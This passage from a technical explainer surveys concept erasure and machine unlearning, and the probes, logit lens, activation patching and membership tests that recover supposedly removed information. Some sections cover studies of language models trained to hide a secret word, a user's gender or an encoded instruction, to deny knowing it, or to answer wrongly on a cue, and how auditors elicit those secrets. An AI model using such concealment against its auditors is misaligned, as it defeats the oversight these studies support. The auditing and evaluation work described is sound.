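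The leak was also uneven across tweets. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment ten times from different random starting points and looked for tweets to which at least nine of the ten new classifiers gave the same label. They found 946, and the label was correct for 776 (82%). Many contained telltale words or sentence structures. They suspected that rare words were part of the cause, because the encoder had received too few updates on them.

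Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by making it larger, raising λ and using several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the new classifier's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but two raised it to 57.4%, and with ten the encoder could no longer learn its main task. In one run with λ = 2, the new classifier scored 42.8% on gender. They counted this as a leak of 7.2 points, the same as a score of 57.2%.

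### Training towards uncertainty instead of error

Pittaluga and colleagues tried to fix the objective. They argued that standard updates drive the classifier towards confident wrong predictions, which it can correct by reversing its outputs. They instead trained the encoder to push the classifier towards the opposite of its current prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. In the one-number example, this pushes *a* down while the old classifier is right and back up once it is wrong, so *a* hovers around zero, and smaller steps keep it closer.

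They tested both kinds of update on photographs. An encoder turned each photograph into a small 28 × 28 image that was supposed to hide whether the scene was an army base while still showing whether it was an airport terminal, or the reverse. They then froze the encoders and trained new classifiers until their accuracy stopped improving:

| Hidden scene | Update | Adversary at the end of training | New classifier, test images |
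|---|---|---|---|
| Army base | Standard | 51.1% | 84.3% |
| Army base | Flipped label | 52.1% | 65.3% |
| Airport terminal | Standard | 50.1% | 84.5% |
| Airport terminal | Flipped label | 53.6% | 73.5% |

Standard updates scored slightly better than flipped labels during training but turned out far worse. For the airport terminal, they were hardly better than blurring the photographs, which left 86.9%. The encoders trained with flipped labels still supported the useful task, with 91.6% accuracy on airport terminals and 95.6% on army bases.

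The experiment doesn't show that inversion caused the difference. The adversary ended near 50% under both updates, so the final encoders had not inverted its answers. The new classifiers may instead have found visual cues that the adversary had not yet learned to use. Pittaluga and colleagues had to train these classifiers for between 1 and 4.5 million iterations on hidden scenes, whereas classifiers on the original photographs passed 90% within 20,000. If they had stopped early, they would have reported much better privacy.

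### What exact linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, calculates the edit to the activations directly instead of training against a classifier. It covers linear classifiers, which multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. It proves that no linear classifier can predict an attribute better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average activations are the same for every value of the attribute.

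The proof in one direction assumes that all groups have the same average activations. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activations, so its average score is the same for every group. With a convex loss, replacing the scores with this average never increases the expected loss (Jensen's inequality). So for every linear classifier, there is a constant guess that does at least as well. The flipped encoder doesn't meet the equal-averages condition, because its two groups have averages of −1.11 and +1.11.

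LEACE makes the averages equal by rescaling the activations so that all directions vary equally and independently, deleting the part that correlates with the attribute, and undoing the rescaling. For a yes-or-no attribute, this deletes a single direction. After LEACE was applied to BERT, an older language model, linear classifiers did no better than chance at predicting a person's gender from a short biography, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

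The guarantee applies to the data used to calculate the edit. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes. They measured leakage as the probability that a classifier ranks a random face with the hidden attribute above a random face without it, where 0.5 is chance. Linear classifiers trained and tested on the data used for the edit scored exactly 0.5, as guaranteed. On new faces, they scored between 0.538 and 0.554.

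The edit also applies to one layer, and later layers can rebuild what it removed. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), a linear probe explained 90% of the variation in a measure of galaxies' spatial extent. LEACE reduced this to zero at one layer, but the next attention step made the measure almost as easy to read as before. *LEACE* proposes applying the edit at every layer in turn. Erasing part-of-speech information this way in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no measurable effect.

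### Equal averages with different spreads

Suppose people with the attribute have an activation of +3 or −3, equally often, and everyone else has +1 or −1, also equally often. Both groups average zero, so LEACE changes nothing, and a fully trained logistic regression gives everyone the same probability. But a classifier that squares the activation gets 9 for people with the attribute and 1 for everyone else, so it can always tell them apart.

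Even a linear rule can do better than chance here. Predicting the attribute whenever the activation is above 2 catches half the people who have it and misclassifies nobody without it, so the accuracy is 75% if the two groups are the same size. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers convex losses, including the ones people normally use to train classifiers, and accuracy is not a convex loss.

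Real activations also leak information that linear classifiers miss. After LEACE, linear classifiers scored at most 0.554 on the faces, while He and colleagues' small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

### Attributes that go with the task

Correlated attributes cause another problem, which He and colleagues illustrate with 19,237 chest X-rays. A hospital might share a model's activations so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but want to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% also show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

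A score that is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise would contain no information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis implies, but it would average 0.88 for X-rays with a tube and 0.11 for those without. An edit could make the averages equal by subtracting 0.77 from the score of every X-ray with a tube. Among patients with a collapsed lung, those with a tube would then score 0.23 and those without would score 1. The edit would therefore let anyone who knew the diagnosis tell whether a patient had a tube, which the original score did not allow.

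He and colleagues prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. If the task and the attribute are correlated, no edit can make the averages equal both overall and within each diagnosis while a linear classifier can still detect the diagnosis. They therefore built a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis only:

| | Unedited | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
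|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a tube when the diagnosis is known | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Their version keeps most of the useful signal, but it hides the tube only about as well as ordinary LEACE, which doesn't hide it very well. An ordinary audit would have missed the remaining leak. After LEACE, the best classifier without the diagnosis detected the tube with a score of 0.804. The diagnosis alone scored 0.886, so the activations seemed to add nothing.

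Removing every trace of the attribute from the activations would not solve this either. Suppose the task label and the attribute are independent coin flips, and the activations record only whether the two match. The activations alone give no information about the attribute, but anyone who also knows the label can work it out exactly.

### How far nonlinear erasure has come

Some methods try to defeat nonlinear classifiers by applying a fixed nonlinear function to the activations and then erasing the attribute linearly. This would work on the example with +3 and −3 if the function squared the activations. But a classifier that uses a different function may still find the attribute. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested earlier erasure methods on BERT, and nonlinear classifiers still scored 8 to 14 percentage points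 above chance after even the best of them.

Their own method, Obliviator, minimises a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only when the activations and the attribute are independent. It brought the classifiers they tried close to chance, but somewhat worsened performance on the useful task. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reduced that loss by also training a decoder to rebuild the original activations from the erased ones plus the attribute, so that the encoder removes as little else as possible. With accuracy at predicting gender close to chance, at about 56%, the newer method kept about 74% accuracy at predicting professions, compared with 61% for the best version of Obliviator.

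Simai and colleagues prove that their erasure is complete if the reconstruction is perfect and the erased activations are independent of the attribute. They don't claim that training meets these conditions. The proof also assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else in the activations, but gender is not independent of profession. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes an eraser that is perfect without such training, but it requires knowing the distribution of the activations, and the activations must have finitely many possible values.

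In practice, exact guarantees still cover only linear classifiers on the data used for the edit. For nonlinear classifiers, the evidence is that the ones researchers have tried failed to recover the attribute. *LEACE* conjectures that no efficient method can hide an attribute from all nonlinear classifiers without damaging the rest of the representation, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the attribute in encrypted form. Every classifier that is feasible to train would then score at chance, but someone with the key could still read the attribute exactly.

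## Finding the avoided answer in the hidden layers

A developer who trains a model to defeat a classifier wants to make information in the hidden layers unreadable, while an auditor wants to read it. With open weights, auditors can inspect every layer of an unlearned model, and they often find the answer that the model no longer gives. Showing that the model had kept the answer is harder, because a powerful reading method can supply the answer itself.

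### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. If R_l is the hidden state after layer l, and f is what the next layer computes, then

R_(l+1) = R_l + f(R_l)

Normally only the last hidden state goes through the matrix W that produces the logits. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to an earlier one:

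V_l = W R_l + b

The logit lens applies the model's final rescaling and unembedding matrix to the hidden state at layer l. Softmax then gives a probability for every token, as if the network had ended at that layer. The lens needs no training, so it can't learn the answer from examples.

The layers' results add up, so their contributions to each logit also add up, apart from the rescaling. Suppose that after layer 28 the lens gives the logits from the earlier three-word example, with "Ron" at 72%. If negative training has changed only the last few layers, so that they subtract 5 from the logit of "Ron", its probability in the output is 2%. Ordinary negative training allows this because its loss depends only on the output, so cancelling "Ron" in the last layers can lower the loss as much as removing it from the layers where it arose.

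The lens assumes that a middle layer encodes words the same way the last layer does. When this is false, it may miss an answer that later layers can use.

### Twenty guesses at a deleted fact

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, used the lens to attack GPT-J, an open model from 2021. They took 587 facts from the CounterFact dataset and 454 from zsRE, all of which GPT-J knew and could express in one token. They deleted one fact at a time with ROME, an editing method that changes a single weight matrix.

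Patil and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer was among 20 guesses, because an attacker may be able to check each guess, as with a password, or act on all of them, for example by emailing 20 possible addresses.

One attack built its list of guesses from the most likely tokens at several layers. Another used the tokens whose probability changed most from one layer to the next. If the lens gives "Spain" a probability of 1%, 30%, 45%, 4% and 0% at successive layers, the probability rises by 29 percentage points in one step and later falls by 41 in another. Few tokens change that much, so "Spain" makes the list even though it no longer appears in the output. A third attack sampled replies to reworded versions of the question, without using the hidden layers.

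When ROME trained the model to give the meaningless reply "dummy", the rise-and-fall test recovered 38% of the CounterFact answers within 20 guesses, and 18% with a single guess. Other training objectives gave very different results:

| What the edit trained the model to do | CounterFact: top tokens | CounterFact: rise and fall | CounterFact: rewording | zsRE: top tokens | zsRE: rise and fall | zsRE: rewording |
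|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a false answer | 99.2% | 99.8% | 20.1% | 20.7% | 45.1% | 10.4% |
| Reply "dummy" | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% | 36.8% | 59.1% | 13.0% |
| Make the answer less likely | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% | 41.4% | 43.8% | 15.6% |
| Keep the answer out of each layer's top tokens | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% | 31.3% | 56.8% | 18.5% |
| Maximise entropy at each layer | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% | 18.5% |

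On CounterFact, a model trained to give a false answer almost always still had the true one on the list. On zsRE, the true answer was on the list less than half the time, and in the top-token test, training on false answers hid it better than every other method except maximum entropy. Patil and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the 99% figure from CounterFact can't be taken as typical of this kind of training.

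The maximum-entropy objective makes the lens's probabilities as even as possible at a chosen set of layers. Both hidden-layer tests use those probabilities, so a score of about 2% mainly shows that the training worked as designed. Rewording the question still recovered 28% of the answers on CounterFact. Training on reworded questions as well fixed this only when the attacker used exactly the same wordings. More aggressive edits reduced the leak but lowered accuracy on closely related facts by 27.8 points. Maximum entropy was also much weaker with MEMIT, which spreads the edit over several layers, and the hidden-layer tests still recovered 34% to 40% of the answers there.

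Some CounterFact prompts ask for a continent or someone's native language, and a list of 20 plausible guesses may contain the answer by luck. Patil and colleagues had no model that had never learned the facts for comparison, so we don't know how much of the 22% or 38% is luck, but luck is a poor explanation for the 99%.

### Edited facts that come back

A few extra words in the prompt can also bring an old answer back. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. In their example, a Llama 3 model was edited to complete "The President of the United States is" with Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden. It did so until they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the prompt, and then it went back to Biden.

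When Xie and colleagues put a Wikipedia summary of the old answer in front of the prompt, models edited with ROME reverted to that answer in 55% of test cases, and models edited with the newer AlphaEdit did so in 73%. Both methods had scored 100% on the standard test. These rates are a poor guide to how often edits fail in general, because the researchers built the test set from cases where at least one of three editing methods had already failed.

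They then used the lens to trace the old answer through the network. It ranked below the new answer in the early layers but above it in later layers, where a few attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one) added the old answer to the residual stream. In Llama 3 models edited with ROME, switching off the heads that most favoured the old answer lowered its probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%.

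So these heads help cause the reversal, but the experiment doesn't show where the old answer comes from. It may be stored in the model's weights, or the heads may copy a name mentioned in the added text. Repeating the experiment on a model that never learned the fact would help distinguish these explanations. Xie and colleagues also tried the approach on unlearned Llama 3.2 models. Removing the most relevant tenth of the directions in which certain heads write lowered the forgotten answer's probability from 54% to 29%.

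### Models that use a word they must not say

Hidden knowledge is easier to study in a model that has to use it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the board game Taboo. Each copy had its own word, which never appeared in its training conversations or prompts, so it had to infer the word from other hints to produce good ones.

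While the "smile" model was giving hints, the lens's probability for "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37, often at ordinary tokens such as "the" or an apostrophe. The researchers therefore averaged each word's probability at layer 32 over the whole reply, dropped any word the model had used, ranked the rest, and took the top of the list.

They also tried a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often match a feature to a recognisable concept. The table gives the share of models whose word came up in at least one of ten attempts, and the share of all attempts that worked:

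| Method | At least once in ten attempts | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the reply with "My secret word is", before any hints | 15% | 2% |
| The same, after three rounds of hints | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
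| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

The hidden layers did contain the word, but another language model could usually work it out from the hints alone.

In a second study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) added two kinds of secret. One set of models gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender while denying that they knew the user's gender. Another model followed an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, but refused to reveal the instruction. A smaller language model acted as auditor and tried to guess each secret, with or without evidence from the hidden layers.

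An earlier draft of that study overestimated how well the hidden-layer methods worked. The researchers had trained the Taboo and gender models only on conversations related to the secret, which biased the activations towards it. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. The 20 models in the first study were also trained only on Taboo conversations, so its hidden-layer results may be too high for the same reason.

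On ordinary requests, evidence from the hidden layers generally still improved the auditor's guesses. The same evidence from the original Gemma model was no help, which suggests that the signal came from the secret and not from the method. (The original Llama model behind the Base64 test gave a slight signal, because it could already decode some Base64.)

When the auditor's prompt asked for the secret directly, hidden-layer evidence helped less, and it hardly helped at all with the Taboo models. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without retrieving the secret, so the secret may never enter the activations. Starting the model's reply for it, or having it write the user's next message, worked more than 90% of the time for the gender and Base64 secrets. An auditor who probes a model only while it refuses could therefore miss an answer that the model's weights still encode.

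### Models that answer wrongly on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, studied models that give wrong answers instead of declining to answer. They trained the models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Then they trained linear probes on prompts where the models were truthful and applied the probes to prompts with "Bob".

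The probes usually picked out the correct answer anyway, especially in the middle layers. On a scale where 0% matches the model's wrong outputs and 100% matches its truthful ones, the best probes reached 89%, and 75% on questions harder than the ones they had trained on. Dingeto's 2026 probe also recovered most of the answers that models concealed when prompted to answer wrongly.

Using different questions for training and testing guards against a probe that simply learns the answers. But a quirky model must still answer correctly whenever "Bob" is absent, so its training favors continuing to compute the correct answer, whereas unlearning does not. Success on quirky models therefore shows that a probe can find an answer the model is computing, but not that unlearned models still compute the answers they were trained to avoid.

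### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe uses whatever helps it predict the label, and with enough capacity it can learn part of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict these labels. The model can't have learned random labels, so any success must come from the probe memorising which label goes with each word. A probe that does much better on the real task than on this control is more likely to be using information from the model.

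The text-producing probes that Reisizadeh and colleagues used on unlearned models need this kind of check. Each probe starts as a copy of the model's own matrix W, so it is initially a logit lens, and is then trained further on one layer's hidden states. In Llama2-7b, this matrix has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 131 million weights. On the news benchmark, the researchers trained each probe on 80 of their 100 questions.

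Testing on the other 20 questions rules out simple memorisation, but related questions can still share information. The TOFU part of the study used 400 questions about 20 fictitious authors. If an author's questions appear in both parts of the split, a probe can learn from a training question that the author grew up in Seoul and use this to answer a test question. Reisizadeh and colleagues don't describe splitting the questions by author. They also don't describe training the same probes on a model that never saw the forget set, which would show how well a probe can do without retained knowledge.

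Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, show why this comparison matters. They worked with image classifiers that sort photographs into ten classes, and made them unlearn one class, aeroplanes. They then froze each network and trained a new linear layer to recognise all ten classes from its last hidden layer:

| Model | Accuracy on aeroplanes, model's own output | Accuracy on aeroplanes, linear probe |
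|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Retrained without aeroplanes | 0% | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% |

The probe scored 45.1% on the retrained network, compared with 10% for guessing, even though that network was not trained on any aeroplanes from this set of photographs. The probe learned from labelled aeroplanes, and a network that can tell ships from birds already computes shapes and colours that help. SCRUB's score of 46% is therefore no evidence that knowledge survived, but POUR-P's 83.4% is, because it is 38 points higher than the retrained network's score.

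### Different from a retrained model, but how?

Yong and colleagues also compared the networks' hidden layers directly using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. They trained ten reference networks from different starting points to allow for the randomness of training. For photographs of aeroplanes, two reference networks typically had a similarity of 0.78 to 0.84.

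All seven unlearning methods fell outside this range. SCRUB scored 0.52 and POUR-P 0.63, while the original network scored 0.58. An extra retrained network, held back as a check, scored 0.80.

This shows that the unlearned networks differ from retrained ones, but the difference need not contain anything about aeroplanes. For example, SCRUB's layers look very unlike a retrained network's, yet the probe recovers almost exactly as much from both. UNSIR scored 0.02, but it had also reduced accuracy on the retained classes to 28%, so much of the difference must be damage. CKA is better at showing that someone altered the model than at recovering what they removed.

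Yong and colleagues treat a score outside the range as evidence of a mismatch, but they don't treat a score inside it as proof of forgetting.

### A probe that is always wrong

A common way of testing probes can produce scores far below chance even when the hidden layers contain no trace of the answer. Such a score alone therefore doesn't show that the probe has found an inverted trace, such as the flipped sign that a badly chosen adversarial objective can produce.

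Suppose a researcher has 20 statements, half true and half false, and the model's hidden states contain no useful information about them. The researcher trains a probe on 19 of the statements, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for all 20. If the left-out statement is true, the training set has 9 true statements and 10 false ones. A probe that finds no pattern predicts the more common label, "false", and is wrong. If the left-out statement is false, the probe predicts "true" and is wrong again, so it scores 0%.

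The probe gets every held-out statement wrong, which a guesser would do only about once in a million attempts. Reversing its answers would give 100% accuracy, but the probe still can't classify new statements. Its errors depend on each held-out statement's label only because removing that statement changes the balance of labels in the training set.

Holding out one true and one false statement at a time avoids this problem. A more general check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the entire procedure many times. If the probe also scores well below 50% with shuffled labels, the testing method is causing the low scores.

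### Putting the missing features back

Even an accurate probe with good controls shows only that a layer contains information, which the rest of the model may never use. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by changing the hidden state and observing the output, though the result depends heavily on the values they substitute.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, applied 12 unlearning methods to an image classifier and tried to restore the forgotten class, birds. With a sparse autoencoder, they found 20 features that were typical of birds. They ran each photograph through both the original and the unlearned model, and changed each of these features in the unlearned model to

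new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

If a feature is 3 in the original model and 0 in the unlearned one, its new value is 30. The rest of the unlearned model then classified the photograph:

| Method | Accuracy on birds before | Restored at layer 8 | Restored at layer 9 | Restored at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without birds | 0% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
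| Training on random labels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SalUn | 0% | 63.3% | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods suppress information without deleting it. But their test gives the same result for the model retrained without birds. They attribute this to pretraining, because the network had learned from a much larger collection of photographs before fine-tuning on these ten classes. That may well be part of the reason, and if so, the retrained model is a poor baseline for a model with no information about birds.

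However, the test also inserts amplified bird features from a model that recognises birds, so a high score may mean only that the later layers respond to those features, wherever they came from. EU-K's scores of zero are also hard to interpret, because EU-K resets some of the network's layers. This may have broken the link between the features and the label "bird" without removing anything from the earlier layers.

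### Moving hidden states into the original model

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another and measures the effect. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, patched hidden states from the unlearned model into the original one, the opposite direction from Jang and colleagues. The unlearned model's later layers may be what blocks the answer, while the original model's later layers can still decode it if the patched state encodes it.

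They used Llama 3.2 1B and the TOFU authors. At the positions where the model predicts the answer, they replaced the original model's hidden state at one layer with the unlearned model's, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. They did the same with hidden states from a reference model that had never seen the forgotten authors. The share erased at layer l is

E_l = D_l(unlearned) / D_l(reference)

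where D_l is the average fall per token. Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. The overall score averages E_l over the layers where the reference model's states cause a fall of more than 0.05, with more weight on layers where that fall is larger. A score of 0 means that the unlearned model's states work as well as the original's, and 1 means that they are at least as unhelpful as those of the reference model.

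In one example, a developer had trained the model to prefer "I don't know" to the answer "historical fiction":

| Layer | Fall with the reference model's state | Fall with the unlearned model's state | Share erased, patching | Share erased, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1 |
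| 15 (last) | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

At layer 13, patching in the reference model's state cut the probability of a typical answer token to 27% of its original value, while patching in the unlearned model's state cut it only to 74%. Across all layers, the estimated share erased was 0.209 with patching and 0.801 with the lens. Unlearning had changed how the middle layers encoded the answer, so the lens could no longer decode it there, but the original model's later layers could.

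This test is better safeguarded than most probes because it trains nothing, so it can't learn the answer from the forget set. Later layers might retrieve the answer from the original model's hidden states, which remain in place for the rest of the prompt, but they could do so equally well after receiving the reference model's state. Dividing by the reference model's fall accounts for this.

One limitation is that the researchers feed the model the correct answer token by token. The test therefore partly measures how well the model predicts "fiction" after being given "historical", which is easier than producing the whole answer.

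Lee and colleagues tested the score on models whose training data was known. Models that had never seen 10%, 50% or 100% of the forget set scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00, respectively. They also compared 30 models trained on the forget set with 30 trained without it. Given one model from each group, the score ranked the pair correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the lens and 64.8% for CKA. A threshold of 0.77 separated the two groups best.

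They then scored 150 unlearned models from eight methods. For each method, they picked the version that did best on standard measures of forgetting, privacy and usefulness:

| Method | How it trains the model | Share erased |
|---|---|---|
| IdkNLL | To reply "I don't know" | 0.251 |
| GradDiff | Gradient ascent, plus training on the retain set | 0.515 |
| NPO | Gentler penalty on the answer | 0.619 |
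| RMU | To push hidden states in a random direction | 0.667 |
| IdkDPO | To prefer "I don't know" to the answer | 0.686 |
| SimNPO | A simplified version of NPO | 0.739 |
| AltPO | To prefer plausible alternative answers | 0.816 |
| UNDIAL | To imitate its own output with the answer's logit lowered | 0.871 |

Only AltPO and UNDIAL score above 0.77. Plain refusal training erased the least, which fits the earlier finding that models trained to refuse still do well in forced-choice tests. The amount erased also varied by type of question. In one IdkNLL model, the score was 0.624 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for names, titles and other facts. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a denial of a yes-or-no answer but has no particular connection to a person's name.

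The method can also work without a reference model, using only the fall from the unlearned model's states. This version ranked the 150 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.994. But it can't show whether a model has reached the level of ignorance, because the measurement doesn't establish that level.

Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. If the original model can recover the answer from the unlearned model's hidden states but not from the reference model's, the unlearned model's states must contain something useful about it. A high score could mean that the answer is gone, or that unlearning distorted the states too badly for the original model to use them. Because the score is capped at 1, damage beyond the reference level gets the same score as perfect forgetting. UNDIAL has the highest score in the table, but tests based on the probabilities it assigns to the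 forgotten texts easily distinguish it from the reference model.

### When nothing turns up

A failed search doesn't prove that the model no longer encodes the answer. The lens missed "historical fiction" because the encoding had moved, and it missed the facts Patil and colleagues tested after training had flattened the probabilities it reads. Simple probes can also fail where more flexible ones succeed. RMU had looked secure when its developers tested it with linear probes, and the RMU model scored lower than the NPO model on the multiple-choice biology questions (31.2% versus 42.5%). But in Reisizadeh and colleagues' tests, text-producing probes recovered more forbidden material from the RMU model than from the NPO model.

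When a model has been trained against a probe, the probe's failure to find an answer is even harder to interpret. Reisizadeh and colleagues' unlearning method, PARS, trains text-producing probes at several layers and changes the model so that they fail. On TOFU, the model answered 13.0% of the forgotten questions correctly after PARS, compared with 18.6% after NPO and 26.7% before unlearning. As with other adversarial training, success against these probes is weak evidence that other probes would also fail.

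PARS may also make it easy to tell that a model has been altered. On a membership test that looks at the least likely tokens in a text, the original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and the PARS model scored −104.6. The study treats lower scores as better forgetting and gives no score for a model that never saw the texts, but such a model seems unlikely to score anywhere near −105.

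A negative result is more informative when the same probe finds the answer in the original model and does as badly on the unlearned model as on a reference model that never learned the answer. Success on the original model shows that the probe can detect the answer when it is present. The comparison with the reference model holds only for the layer and prompts tested. Prompts that make the model use the information are better than prompts it refuses.

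The number of questions also matters. If a probe recovers none of 20 held-out answers, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the true recovery rate is still 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require about 300 questions, with the probe failing on all of them.

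## Comparing an unlearned model with one never trained on the data

Probes and patching test for an answer in particular places in a model. A more general test compares the whole unlearned model with the reference model. By the strict definition, unlearning succeeds only if nobody can tell the two apart.

Because training runs vary, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense*, compare the distribution of unlearned models with the distribution of retrained ones. Suppose an observer receives one model, which is equally likely to come from either distribution. The best possible guess about its origin is right with probability

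½ × (1 + d)

where d is the total variation distance between the distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If d is 0, no test can beat a coin flip, whatever it measures. A real test gives only a lower limit on d. A test that is right 80% of the time shows that d is at least 0.6, but a test that does no better than a coin flip may just be a bad test.

This definition penalises a model for making the target too unlikely, whereas an accuracy score keeps improving as the target becomes less likely. Suppose the reference model gives "Ron" a probability of 3% after the prompt about Harry Potter's two best friends. An unlearned model fails the test if it gives "Ron" 70%, but also if it gives 0.0001%. Gradient ascent tends to cause the second failure because it keeps pushing the probability down, however low it already is. The resulting model almost never says "Ron",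 but the unusually low probability reveals that training targeted the name.

### An error in either direction

Membership inference is the usual way to run this comparison. The observer has texts from the forget set and similar texts that the model never saw, and tries to use the model's probabilities to tell them apart.

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark around this test. They took BBC news articles published after the release of Llama 2 and divided them at random into a forget set, a retain set and a holdout set that no model trained on. They measured how unfamiliar a text was to a model using only the tokens the model rated least likely, because a model trained on a text rarely gives its unusual words a very low probability.

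The area under the curve (AUC) summarises how well this measure separates the two groups. If the observer picks one removed text and one unseen text at random, the AUC is the probability that the removed one looks less familiar. The benchmark then computes

PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of reference model) / AUC of reference model

The reference model's AUC on the news articles was 0.47, which gives these values:

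| AUC of unlearned model | PrivLeak | How an observer can pick out the removed text in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100% | Choose the more familiar text, always right |
| 0.47 | 0% | Hardly better than guessing |
| 0.5 | +6% | Guess |
| 1 | +113% | Choose the less familiar text, always right |

At an AUC of 0 the model still remembers the removed texts. At 1, training has made them stranger to the model than texts it never saw, and the observer can identify them just as reliably by reversing the rule. (The scale is lopsided because the formula divides by the reference model's AUC, so +50% and −50% aren't equally bad.)

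### Gradient ascent and NPO on news articles

Besides PrivLeak, the benchmark measures word overlap when the model continues a removed article, when it answers questions about removed articles, and when it answers questions about retained ones.

| Model | Continuing removed articles | Questions on removed articles | PrivLeak | Questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
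| Reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4% | 0.0 |
| NPO, plus training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |

Gradient ascent on its own has the best PrivLeak score of the four methods, but only because it broke the model. The broken model assigns low probability to every text, so the removed texts don't stand out. A single question about a retained article would distinguish this model from the reference model.

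Gradient ascent with added training on the retain set scores 31.0 on questions about removed articles. This is close to the reference model's 33.1, so forgetting would look nearly perfect on a benchmark that used only questions. But a PrivLeak of 108.1% means an AUC of about 0.98, so an observer could pick out the removed article in almost every pair.

A model unlearned using NPO with retain-set training fails to match the reference model in two ways. It reproduces the removed articles' wording far less, but answers questions about them much better. Training has suppressed the text but left much of the information, which is consistent with learned avoidance.

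Another way to protect retained text is to penalise the model for changing its original predictions on that text. With this penalty, gradient ascent and NPO both scored about −96%, close to the original model's score. Lee, Huang and colleagues also tested a version of Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method that adjusts the predictions as the model writes. It continued the removed articles about as badly as the reference model did (19.7 against 20.8), but its PrivLeak was 109.6%. Their table labels this result as too little unlearning, which must be a slip, because that would make the score −109.6%, and scores can't fall below −100%.

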